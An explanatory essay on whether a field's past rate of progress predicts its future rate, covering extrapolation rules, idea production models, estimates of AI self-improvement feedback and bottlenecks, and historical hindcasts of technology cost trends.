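# Whether a Field's Past Rate of Progress Predicts Its Future Rate

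## The question and how a rate of progress is defined

A research field's rate of progress is the change in a stated measure of its achievement per unit of time, such as percentage points gained on a test per year or extra kilograms of wheat per hectare per decade. Forecasters often start with a field's past rate and extrapolate, which means they fit a pattern to past data and assume it will continue. A well-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years.

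All of this assumes that a field's past rate of progress helps predict its future rate. That assumption now matters a great deal in artificial intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the policy research organisation RAND, lists extrapolation among the main ways of forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Forecasts of its arrival range from the next few years to the middle of the century and beyond, and the difference matters to anyone who has to prepare. If AGI arrives in the late 2020s, the report notes, a government that assesses AI once a year will learn what it needs to know too late to act.

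### A rate needs a measure

Unlike speed, research progress has no agreed unit, so nobody can answer "How fast is AI advancing?" until someone chooses what to measure. The measures people choose fall into three kinds.

Some measures track achievement, meaning what the field can do. In AI this is usually the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems; in medicine it might be the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis. Analysts often follow only the frontier, the best result anyone in the field has achieved at a given time. Other measures track inputs, the resources a field uses to advance, such as researchers, money, computing power and data. A third kind divides achievement by inputs. Sarma and colleagues describe all three for AI, as growth in benchmark performance, in the computing power used to train models, and in algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability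 developers get from each unit of computing power. Research productivity is also a measure of the third kind, the progress made per unit of research input.

A field can speed up on one of these measures while slowing down on another. Suppose 100 researchers add 10 points to their field's index in one year, and 400 researchers add 20 points the year after. The rate of progress has doubled, but research productivity has halved, from 0.1 points per researcher to 0.05. A forecaster who expects the yearly gain to double again is assuming, probably without stating it, either that the workforce will quadruple again or that productivity will stop falling. She can't determine from the achievement series which, if either, is true, so she would need to look at budgets and hiring.

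The choice of input also affects the forecast. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much work on AI forecasting, published a framework that uses time, researcher-years or computing power to count the "trials" that might have produced AGI. If a field's yearly use of computing power doubles every year, next year's use will exceed that of all earlier years combined, so a forecaster who counts computing power will expect much more progress soon than one who counts years.

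Measures of achievement also have defects. A test with a maximum score stops registering progress once systems approach that score, and a test that every system fails gives no rate to extrapolate. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, thinks the second defect is the serious one for AI. He argues that extrapolation works better for tasks that AI already performs with some minimal competence, and badly for tasks it cannot yet do. He reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could do and notes that it omits question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, all of which people regarded as central by 2025. Extending the trends in that table would therefore not have forecast progress in any of these areas.

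Measuring the share of the way a field has come towards some final goal is not a reliable way round these problems, because the goal can move. According to *The AI Progress Paradox*, people grasp the full size of a task like human-level AI only after solving parts of it, so progress raises the estimate of what remains. Hindsight creates the opposite bias, because it is easy to define a field by the things that happened to go well. In *AI Progress Estimate*, the economist Robin Hanson guarded against this by asking the AI researchers he surveyed how far each area had come as people conceived of it twenty years earlier.

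### Two readings and three forecasts

Even with a measure settled, a forecaster has to decide what it means for the rate to stay the same. On a linear scale equal distances stand for equal amounts, so the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 20 to 30. On a logarithmic scale equal distances stand for equal ratios, and the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the one from 20 to 40, or from 500 to 1,000. Each scale has its own rate. For readings y1 and y2 at times t1 and t2:

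linear rate = (y2 − y1) / (t2 − t1)

logarithmic rate = (ln y2 − ln y1) / (t2 − t1)

The doubling time is ln 2, about 0.69, divided by the logarithmic rate. A quantity that grows by the same percentage in every period grows exponentially, so it curves upwards on a linear chart and forms a straight line on a logarithmic one.

Now take an invented index that goes from 10 to 20 in one period. What will it be two periods later?

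A field whose index rises from 10 to 20 in one period will reach 40 two periods later if it keeps adding the same number of points, and 80 if it keeps doubling. A third possibility is an S-curve, which starts out almost exponential and flattens as it nears a limit. In the standard (logistic) version, the ratio of distance covered to distance remaining grows by a constant factor each period. With a ceiling of 100, that ratio rises from 10/90, or 1/9, to 20/80, or 1/4, a factor of 2.25. Two more periods of growth at that factor bring the ratio to about 1.27, which puts the index at about 56.

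| Rule | What stays constant | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10 points added per period | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Exponential | index doubles each period | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| S-curve, ceiling 100 | ratio of covered to remaining grows 2.25 times | 10 | 20 | 36 | 56 | 74 |

All three rules fit the two known readings perfectly, and all three can be said to hold the past rate constant. The S-curve's forecast is less certain than the table suggests because it depends on a ceiling that may be unknown. A ceiling of 1,000 gives 77 at period 3, close to the exponential forecast, while a ceiling of 40 gives 36, which is below the straight-line forecast.

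More readings help less than one might hope, because an S-curve far below its ceiling is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. For example, METR, which tests AI models, fitted an exponential to its measurements of time horizons (the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate). In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the same measurements and argued that the data alone could not rule out either shape. To choose between the two, a forecaster needs a reason from outside the series, such as a known physical limit or an input that is about to run short.

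The scale also decides how far along a field appears to be. If the invented index keeps doubling, it will stand at 320 after five periods and 10,240 after ten. On a linear scale, 320 is about 3% of the way to 10,240, and dividing five periods by that share gives a total of around 165 periods. On a logarithmic scale, 320 is exactly halfway. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* makes a constant rate the condition for converting the share of the way covered into a date for human-level AI, so the resulting date depends heavily on which scale the respondents had in mind.

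### Trend breaks and the outside view

A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress, as opposed to noise around an unchanged rate. One disappointing year is not a break, but several in a row may be. Analysts usually need later data to tell, which makes breaks hard to account for in forecasts made at the time.

Whether a break has occurred can depend on the scale. Suppose an index runs 10, 20, 40, 60, 80. On a logarithmic chart, progress is steady up to 40 and then slows sharply. On a linear chart, progress speeds up after the second reading, when the gain per period rises from 10 to 20 points, and then stays steady. Two people who accept the same data could therefore disagree about whether progress is slowing.

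Extrapolation assumes that a trend will continue, so it will miss both breakthroughs and plateaus. This is Sarma and colleagues' main reservation about the method. A forecaster who suspects a break in the trend also has two past rates to choose from, the long-run one and the recent one, and they can give different years for the same milestone.

One remedy is to look beyond the field and take the outside view, which means judging a case by the record of similar cases instead of by its own details. *Beware the 'inside view'*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, illustrates this with a textbook that he and a team were writing in the 1970s. After a year of work, the members' estimates of how much longer they would need clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's expert on curricula how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none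 of the others had taken less than seven years. The book took eight years. Kahneman calls the closeness of that match a fluke, but he thinks the team went wrong by extending its own early pace, since the first chapters were the easy ones and nobody had allowed for the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic delays to come. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes the general habit of treating each problem as unique and neglecting the statistics of the past.

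The meaning of "outside view" has drifted in debates about AI. Hanson used the term for a calculation that extended researchers' estimates of progress in their own areas "at current rates of progress". Kahneman's team had also extended its own pace, but Kahneman calls that the inside view. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo lists trend extrapolation among both the things he has heard people call outside views and the things he has heard them call inside views. The original meaning is more useful because it distinguishes extrapolating AI's own trend from asking how often other fields with similar trends kept them up, which is the outside view. The weak point of the outside view is the choice of comparison cases, which Open Philanthropy concedes takes highly subjective judgement when the subject is AGI.

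### What it means for a past rate to predict

A field that advanced last decade will probably advance in the next, so the useful test of a past rate is whether it gives more accurate forecasts than a rival rule. Meteorologists call this skill, which WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* explains as accuracy relative to a reference forecast. Two common references are persistence, which assumes that conditions will stay as they are, and climatology, the long-run average for the place and season.

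The research counterpart of persistence is the assumption that a field will keep its own recent rate, and the counterpart of climatology is the assumption that it will advance at the average rate of all fields. Suppose a field has grown by 30% a year, the average field grows by 10%, and this field then grows by 18% a year over the next decade. The field's own past rate misses by 12 points and the average misses by 8, so the average is the better forecast. A forecast of 20%, halfway between the two, misses by only 2. In meteorology, according to *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, a weighted mix of the two rules forecasts better than either does alone, so for research it makes sense to ask how much weight to give a field's own history. The weight could be close to one for some measures and close to zero for others, and it probably shrinks as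 the forecast reaches further ahead.

One field over one decade provides very little evidence about whether past rates of progress predict future ones. A fair test needs hindcasts for many fields and many dates. A hindcast is a forecast made using only the data available at some past date, then scored against what happened next.

The average rate across all fields is a fairly weak alternative to extrapolating a field's own past rate. Expert judgement is another alternative, and experts can consider things that no record of past progress contains, such as a new instrument or a cut in funding. For tasks that AI cannot yet do, Erdil favours reasoning from how hard the task is, using estimates of the computing power and data that a human brain needs to learn it. If any of these methods reliably beats extrapolation, forecasters have less reason to care how fast a field has moved.

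### The three claims

The simplest claim is that a field's rate of progress persists. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson defends a version of it, saying the most reasonable default is to assume that future AI progress will look like past progress in computer science and other technical areas. This holds only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stay roughly the same; if they change, he says, past experience stops being relevant. In the strong form of the claim, a field that doubled its achievement every two years will go on doing so. In the weak form, fast fields tend to stay faster than slow ones, even if all of them slow down. Only the strong form gives a date for a milestone, but the weak form would be enough to make a field's own history a better predictor than the average of all fields.

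Another claim is that conceptual errors early in a field's life distort its past rate, and that the field can remove them. These errors are mistaken beliefs, shared across a field, that steer work away from approaches that would have succeeded with the means then available. Hanson remembers presenting a paper on probability at a leading AI conference in 1991 and being asked how it could be AI, since it used maths. The field later embraced probability. If such resistance delayed the field by years, its record understates how fast it can progress now. A field that took twenty years to cover ground it could have covered in twelve would move about 1.7 times as fast without the errors.

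That correction applies only if two things are true. The errors must have held the field back, which means that the neglected approach would have worked with the computers, data and instruments of the day. The field must also be making fewer errors now than it used to. If researchers shed old mistakes and pick up new ones at about the same pace, the past rate already includes the usual slowdown from errors and needs no adjustment. Hanson doubted in 2012 that AI would progress more than twice as fast even with a perfect balance between theory and application and between general and specific results.

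The last claim is that a field's most productive researchers set its pace. These star scientists are the top few percent by output, citations, funding or honours, depending on the definition. If the claim is right, a forecaster should give more weight to them and less to total headcount, and a field could depart from its trend because a few people arrived, retired or moved to a rival laboratory. Hanson, by contrast, holds that most innovation consists of many small advances, and that even big ideas need many small matching insights before they work.

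Unequal output alone would not establish the claim. The top 5% of researchers might produce half of a field's results, but others might have reached the same results a year later. In that case, losing the top 5% would delay the field by about a year, and its rate afterwards could be much the same.

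## Models of research: when a steady rate should continue

Growth economists use a simple model of how research effort produces progress, which gives conditions under which a field's past rate should continue. Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies, and others have since applied it to computer chips, crop yields, medicine and AI.

### The idea production function

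The model has one central equation, the idea production function:

growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

- A is the level the field has reached, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the productivity of an economy. The equation gives its growth in percent a year.
- S is research effort, for instance the number of researchers.
- α (alpha) is a constant that depends on the units.
- λ (lambda) measures how well effort adds up at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the rate of progress. If it is below 1, they produce less than twice the rate, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
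- β (beta) measures how quickly progress gets harder. If β is 1, a field that has doubled its level needs twice the effort (with λ at 1) to keep growing at the same percentage. If β is 0, progress never gets harder.

Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses the same equation but writes R for effort and leaves out α.

Suppose effort grows at a rate n, and call the field's own growth rate g. Taking logarithms of both sides and asking how they change over time gives

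yearly change in the logarithm of g = λn − βg

Growing effort pushes the rate up, and growing difficulty pulls it down. The two balance when

g = λn / β

A field whose effort grows steadily will drift towards a steady rate of progress and then stay there, which is the best theoretical reason for expecting a past rate to continue. If the field is moving faster than the steady rate, difficulty grows faster than effort and progress slows. If it is moving more slowly, progress speeds up.

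If λ = 1, β = 2 and effort grows by 6% a year, the steady rate is 1 × 6% / 2, or 3% a year. This field's record could be a straight line on a logarithmic chart for fifty years, while the number of researchers doubles about every twelve years and each researcher's contribution to the growth rate halves over the same period.

Now suppose the number of researchers stops growing. Nobody leaves, and everyone works as hard as before, but only the difficulty term remains. The rate t years later is

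g(t) = g₀ / (1 + βg₀t)

where g₀ is the rate on the day growth in effort stopped. It halves when βg₀t reaches 1, which here takes 1 / (2 × 0.03), or about 17 years. The next halving takes another 33 years. During the first 17 years the field's level rises by 41%, whereas someone who had extrapolated the old trend would have expected 65%.

The field keeps advancing forever, but by an ever smaller percentage each year, without approaching a ceiling as it would on an S-curve. When β is exactly 1, it adds the same absolute amount each year, so exponential growth becomes linear.

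### How much of a steady rate comes from growing inputs

A constant rate of progress can depend entirely on growth in inputs that cannot continue. Computer chips are the best-known example. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The American economy may be a larger example. GDP per person has grown by around 2% a year for 150 years. Of the growth since 1950, Jones credited about 0.3 percentage points to population growth, 0.5 to more schooling, 0.2 to a larger share of people in work, 0.7 to a larger share of people doing research, and 0.3 to a better matching of people and resources to jobs. All of these except population growth have limits. People can't spend their whole lives in school, for example, and no more than 100% of them can do research.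 In his model, the long-run growth rate is therefore far below 2%.

This calculation is rough, as Jones says. He assumes a value for how strongly research effort raises income and infers the growth in research from what is left over, so a different value would change how much growth is credited to each source. He also lists forces that could sustain growth, including talented people in China and India who never had the chance to do research, and AI that does research.

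Jones calculates how long a growth rate of 2% would take to fall halfway to a long-run rate of 1%. It takes 14 years with β = 3, his estimate for the whole economy, and 203 years with β = 0.2, his estimate for chips. Chip progress would slow much sooner than that if research effort stopped growing, because the formula above depends on β multiplied by the current rate, and chip density was growing by 35% a year. Even with a β of 0.2, that rate would halve in about 14 years. For a given β, faster fields slow down sooner because they use up their easy discoveries more quickly.

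If a field had instead grown at 3% for decades with a constant number of researchers, we would naturally infer that β is close to zero and that the rate could continue without growth in inputs.

In practice it is hard to tell which kind of field one is studying. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys ways to estimate the model. The simplest is to divide the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the input. On a steady path this ratio equals λ/β, known as the return to research. In the worked example it is 3% / 6%, or 0.5. But the result depends on what counts as an input. For chess programs, the input could be the few people who work on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software, and in a young field the narrow count can grow much faster than the broad one. The paper also reports that often no measure of inputs fits the record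 significantly better than the assumption that effort makes no difference. This is a serious weakness in any forecast for a single field, although it may reflect noisy data more than the nature of research.

Measured progress also sometimes jumps, which the basic equation does not allow for. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, improved fairly smoothly from 2013 until 2020, when its developers added neural networks and its efficiency jumped. To account for this, Erdil and colleagues add random noise and random jumps to the model. This helps to estimate an average rate but not to predict when the next jump will come.

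### When a field speeds up its own research

So far the field's results have made later work harder and have done nothing to help with it. In AI, the results can also do some of the research. Suppose AI programs do all of it, on a fixed stock of chips. If they find a way to run themselves with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Effort S is then proportional to A, and substituting A for S gives

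growth rate of A = constant · A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the field advances, even without new people or chips. If the two are equal, progress is exponential. If λ is smaller, progress still slows, but less quickly than it would without the feedback.

Suppose that in the field with λ = 1, β = 2 and 6% more researchers each year, each 1% of progress also makes every researcher 1% more productive. Effective effort then grows at 6% + g, and the balance condition 6% + g = 2g gives g = 6%. This partial feedback doubles the steady rate, but the field settles at the new rate and stays there. The table compares five fields that all start at 3% a year, with λ = 1 throughout.

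| Source of research effort | β | Rate at start | After 17 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, growing 6% a year | 2 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Researchers, constant number | 2 | 3% | 1.5% | 0.75% |
| The field's own output only | 2 | 3% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Researchers growing 6% a year, each made more productive by the field's output | 2 | 3% | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| The field's own output only | 0.5 | 3% | 4% | 12% |

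In the last two rows, both fields have sped up after 17 years, and the one heading for a plateau is the faster of the two. An observer who saw a rise from 3% to about 4% could not tell from the rate alone whether it would level off. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a related model, in which rapid progress can occur without self-amplifying feedback, and the feedback can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. In the equation above, if λ exceeds β by only 0.1, a rate of 3% becomes 3.01% a year later, a change too small to notice.

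### Estimates of the feedback in AI

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate the strength of this loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They consider a case where AI can do every task in AI research and the stock of computer hardware then stays fixed. They want to find the return to research, which they define as the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency or capability each time cumulative research effort doubles. In steady growth this return equals λ/β, so progress in the feedback case above accelerates if the return is greater than 1.

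They illustrate this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the next doubling takes only three papers and each later one again needs 1.5 times as many, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total, though no real process would complete them all.

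Forethought's evidence comes mostly from past work by human researchers. In image recognition, the best estimate of the return is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures leave out improvements made after a model's main training and the value of entirely new abilities, so Eth and Davidson adjust upwards to a guess of 1 to 4. They then adjust downwards to 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, which fixed hardware would rule out. The threshold of 1 is in the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, so the estimate gives hardly any reason to expect one outcome over the other.

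A return below 1 would not make progress slow, however. If the return were 0.7 and software doubled in the first month after full automation, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but AI software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly comparable to the current yearly improvement in AI from software and hardware together. With a return of 3, each doubling would take 37% less time than the one before.

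A newer estimate uses data on what AI already contributes. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating even if human labour, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in AI capability from better algorithms)

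They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. They set the return to research at 1 because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the inputs to AI research have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 ECI points, based on the past relationship between computing power and scores. The product exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

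Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence of how much each point adds to productivity, so they use a rough comparison. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and its later model Claude Opus 4.8 are 16 points apart. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that using AI made them four times as productive. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point would add about 9%, which is below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would require a gain of around elevenfold.

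That margin depends on the other numbers. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting the whole process of building a model. If efficiency grows tenfold while inputs triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% would pass. Other corrections go the other way. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a gain on staff's own tasks overstates the gain in research, which also needs computing power. Research inputs may also be growing faster than they assume, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models internally had risen 100-fold in six months. AI progress is probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but that conclusion depends on figures that nobody outside the companies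 can check.

It is also an average over about two years in which the gain per point was probably rising. A forecaster needs the gain from the latest point and the next one, but there is no good measurement of it. In a note that METR (2026) published, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, another of the paper's economists, describe the calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

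On the same figures, AI's recent rate of progress also depends heavily on its inputs. If the return to research and λ are both 1, the halving formula above implies that freezing research effort would halve the rate of improvement in algorithms in about eleven months. It would happen this fast because algorithms are improving threefold every year, which uses up the easy discoveries quickly. Unless AI itself supplies the missing effort, its past rate could become a poor guide to its future rate within a year or two of its budgets levelling off.

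### Bottlenecks

Whether AI can supply that effort depends largely on whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, so a million automated researchers sharing the same machines may achieve little more than a thousand would. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily AI companies substitute between research labor and computing power, using data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They fitted two versions of their model. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

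Forethought gives reasons for thinking the shortage would be manageable. Better software lets each experiment use less computing power, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. The best evidence on the other side is a finding by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that algorithms for the main training run improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small scales. If many of the past gains came from working at sizes nobody had tried before, those gains would end when the sizes stopped growing.

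Training time is another constraint, because a new model can take months to train no matter how skilled its designers are. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an acceleration but not prevent it, since developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run.

Feedback could also produce a burst of progress that soon ends. Suppose that training a model has two steps, each of which takes half the computing power, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI nearly eliminates the computing power that step needs, the total falls by only about half until someone improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues think such "growth spurts" are likely. Jones (2026) argues similarly in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth in the whole economy will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the "weak links" that still need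 people. A forecaster who saw a spurt halfway through would be seeing a real break in the trend, but could easily extrapolate it too far.

### Forecasting without a model

Every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, as many people point out, because nothing physical can grow forever. An epidemic, for example, slows as the virus runs out of people to infect. But we can't tell from this when growth will slow. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that forecasters tend to place the slowdown at the time of their forecast. The UN repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and solar power forecasters kept expecting growth to flatten in the coming year. Alexander considers an S-curve fitted to METR's AI data in early 2026 another example.

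New technologies can also delay a slowdown. Alexander describes the airspeed record as a series of S-curves, because engineers moved to a new kind of engine when the old one reached its limit. The record stopped rising at around 3,500 km/h, when no one had enough reason to pay for the next kind. A forecast based on the limits of propellers, even if it got those limits exactly right, would have underestimated later aircraft speeds.

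Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a thing will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already, for someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend. He dates the current era of AI to 2019, which makes the trend seven years old in 2026, and gives it a 22% chance of ending within two years. The calculation assumes that the observer has arrived at a random point in the trend's life, so the share of its life already over is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least two more years if the seven years so far are at most 7/9 of its total life, and the chance of that is 7/9, or 78%. In general, a trend of age t has a chance of t / (t + x) of lasting at least x more years.

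This assumes a Pareto distribution, in which very long durations are rare but not nearly as rare as under a bell curve. Alexander wonders what the assumption means in the case of AI. The chance of the trend lasting seven more years is 7/14, so the median is seven, but the mean is infinite because the formula leaves a 1% chance of another 693 years and smaller chances of far more. Alexander says both that the trend should last "on average" another seven years and that the median is the time elapsed so far, but only the median is consistent with his 22% chance of the trend ending within two years. A Pareto distribution in which long durations are less likely, with a mean of seven more years, puts that chance at about 40%.

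Even taken at face value, Lindy's law is not much help for long extrapolations. Under the law, a seven-year trend has a 7/17, or 41%, chance of lasting another ten years. The remaining 59% covers any change in the trend, including faster progress.

The choice of starting date is arbitrary, as Alexander concedes. He notes that AI had been improving dramatically since at least 2017, and counting from then raises the chance of two more years to 82%. Someone who thinks the trend last changed slope two years ago should put it at 50%. Using the law therefore still requires recognising when the trend last broke. The assumption that we arrive at a random point in the trend is also doubtful, because people begin asking how long a trend will last when it has become impressive, which may well be late in its life.

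The more important objection is that forecasters are rarely so ignorant. Alexander agrees that understanding the process is better than relying on Lindy's law, and that people who study AI closely know a good deal about data centres and their costs. The research model helps forecasters decide which facts to look for, above all how fast effort is growing and what pays for it. A field that spent a thousandth of the world's output and tripled its spending every year would absorb the entire world economy in a little over six years, so its input growth would have to slow before then, whatever happened to its ideas. A field that already spent a tenth would reach nine-tenths of world output after two more years of tripling. If both fields had kept up their trends for seven years, Lindy's law would give them the same 78% chance of continuing for another two.

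## Tests of extrapolation on past technologies

The growth model gives conditions under which a trend should continue, but we need historical data to know how often trends have continued. The best tests come from technologies, because people in many industries have recorded unit costs for decades.

### Forecasting 53 technologies from their own past

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) is one of the most thorough tests. Farmer and Lafond gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. The rates of decline differed widely. Costs fell by roughly 2% a year for milk, 10% for solar panels, 39% for transistors and 57% for sequencing a human genome.

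People who extend a trend usually draw the best straight line through the logarithms of past costs. Farmer and Lafond instead treated Moore's law, generalised to any cost that falls exponentially, as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

y next year = y this year + μ + shock

Here μ (mu) is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and the shock is a random number that averages zero. If a shortage raises costs by 20%, a forecaster using a fitted line will expect them to fall back to that line. In the random walk, the increase persists and later progress starts from the higher level.

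Farmer and Lafond forecast costs by extending the latest cost at its average rate of change over the previous m years. A forecast τ (tau) years ahead can be wrong because future shocks will push the cost off its path and because the m-year average is only an estimate of the true rate, μ. The yearly shocks have variance σ² and, for now, are assumed to be independent of one another.

- The variances of independent shocks add up, so τ years of future shocks contribute τσ².
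- The estimate of μ is an average of m yearly changes, so its variance is σ²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in μ by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ², so this contributes τ²σ²/m.

The past shocks that distort the estimate of μ are independent of the future ones, so the two contributions also add up:

error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

With ten years of past data, the variance of the forecast error is 20σ² ten years ahead and 60σ² twenty years ahead. Doubling the horizon triples the variance because the error from a misjudged rate grows with each year of the forecast. Once the forecast covers more years than the past data, the misjudged rate is the larger source of error.

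### What the hindcasts showed

Farmer and Lafond then made hindcasts from every possible date, estimating the rate from the previous five yearly changes and forecasting up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts.

A forecast error for milk three years ahead is not directly comparable to one for transistors fifteen years ahead. The study put the errors on the same scale by dividing each one by the technology's own recent volatility and by how much errors should grow over that horizon. If the model is right, the scaled errors should all follow one distribution, Student's t, which resembles a bell curve with fatter tails.

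The simple version of the model failed this test because the actual squared errors were about twice as large as it implied. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelated shocks, meaning that a surprise in one year partly repeats in the next. In their revised model, each year's change includes that year's shock plus a fraction θ of the previous year's. With θ set to 0.63, a shock eventually moves the cost by 1.63 times its original size, and the errors matched the common distribution well.

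The table applies their formulas to a forecaster with ten years of data. All figures are multiples of the variance of yearly changes.

| Years ahead | From future shocks | From a misjudged rate | Total | Total with θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 12.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 35 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 108 |

For a technology as volatile as solar panels, whose yearly changes have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on the logarithmic scale, a forecast error of one standard deviation is a factor of about 2.4 at ten years and almost 5 at twenty.

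The value 0.63 is uncertain. Farmer and Lafond chose it to match the size of the forecast errors. Averaging the estimates from individual technologies gave only 0.25, which their test rejected. Their series are too short to settle which value is right, and the higher one may be compensating for other departures from the model, such as occasional trend breaks. They left those breaks in the data, so the measured errors include the effect of the breaks.

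Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors kept shrinking as they lengthened the window of past data to 16 years, by roughly as much as one would expect if each technology's rate of progress were constant. If rates drifted over time, old data would mislead, and a short recent window would give better forecasts. The one sign of slowing was that progress tended to fall slightly short of the forecast at longer horizons, although the shortfall was not statistically significant up to 11 years, and few series were long enough to test beyond that.

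They did not compare a technology's own rate with the average rate of all technologies, but their figures allow a rough comparison. Most of the chemicals became cheaper by between 2% and 12% a year, with yearly noise of around 7%. Ten years of data give such a rate to within two or three percentage points, which is about as much as one chemical typically differs from another, so a forecaster would do well to combine the chemical's own rate with the average for chemicals. Transistors had noise of 24%, but they improved so much faster than almost everything else that an average across industries would be a very poor forecast for them. The weight a field's own history deserves therefore depends on how much its rate differs from those of other fields, relative to the noise in its record.

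### Time or production

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts depend only on time, although costs do not fall merely because time passes. In 1936, the engineer Theodore Wright proposed that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Economists often interpret this as learning by doing.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law, Moore's law and four others on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They tested each law with hindcasts from every possible date. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's was close behind. Goddard's law, in which cost depends on the current year's production, was worse at short horizons. A law that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but made such large and erratic errors on new data that they dropped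 it from the comparison. For the other laws, the square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 2.5% for each extra year of forecasting. The choice of technology affected the errors about ten times as much as the choice of law.

Wright's and Moore's laws predict costs about equally well because production has usually grown exponentially. If cost falls exponentially at rate r (Moore's law) and cumulative production x grows at rate g, then cost is proportional to x^(−r/g), which is Wright's law. If r is 0.10 and g is 0.35 per year, production doubles about every two years, and each doubling cuts the cost by 18%. As long as both trends last, nobody can tell from the record which law is true.

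Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts if the growth of production slows. If the growth rate g halves, the cost still falls to 37% of its starting level over ten years under Moore's law, but only to 61% under Wright's. The same problem arises when the number of researchers has been growing. These data are little help in choosing between the two laws, because few of the 62 technologies ever had a serious fall in annual production. Wartime production is a better test, since governments buy weapons largely regardless of cost. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a study of American military products in the Second World War, which found that growing experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. If that holds more widely, then in a field whose effort stops growing, extrapolating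 by time alone will overestimate progress and extrapolating by effort alone will underestimate it.

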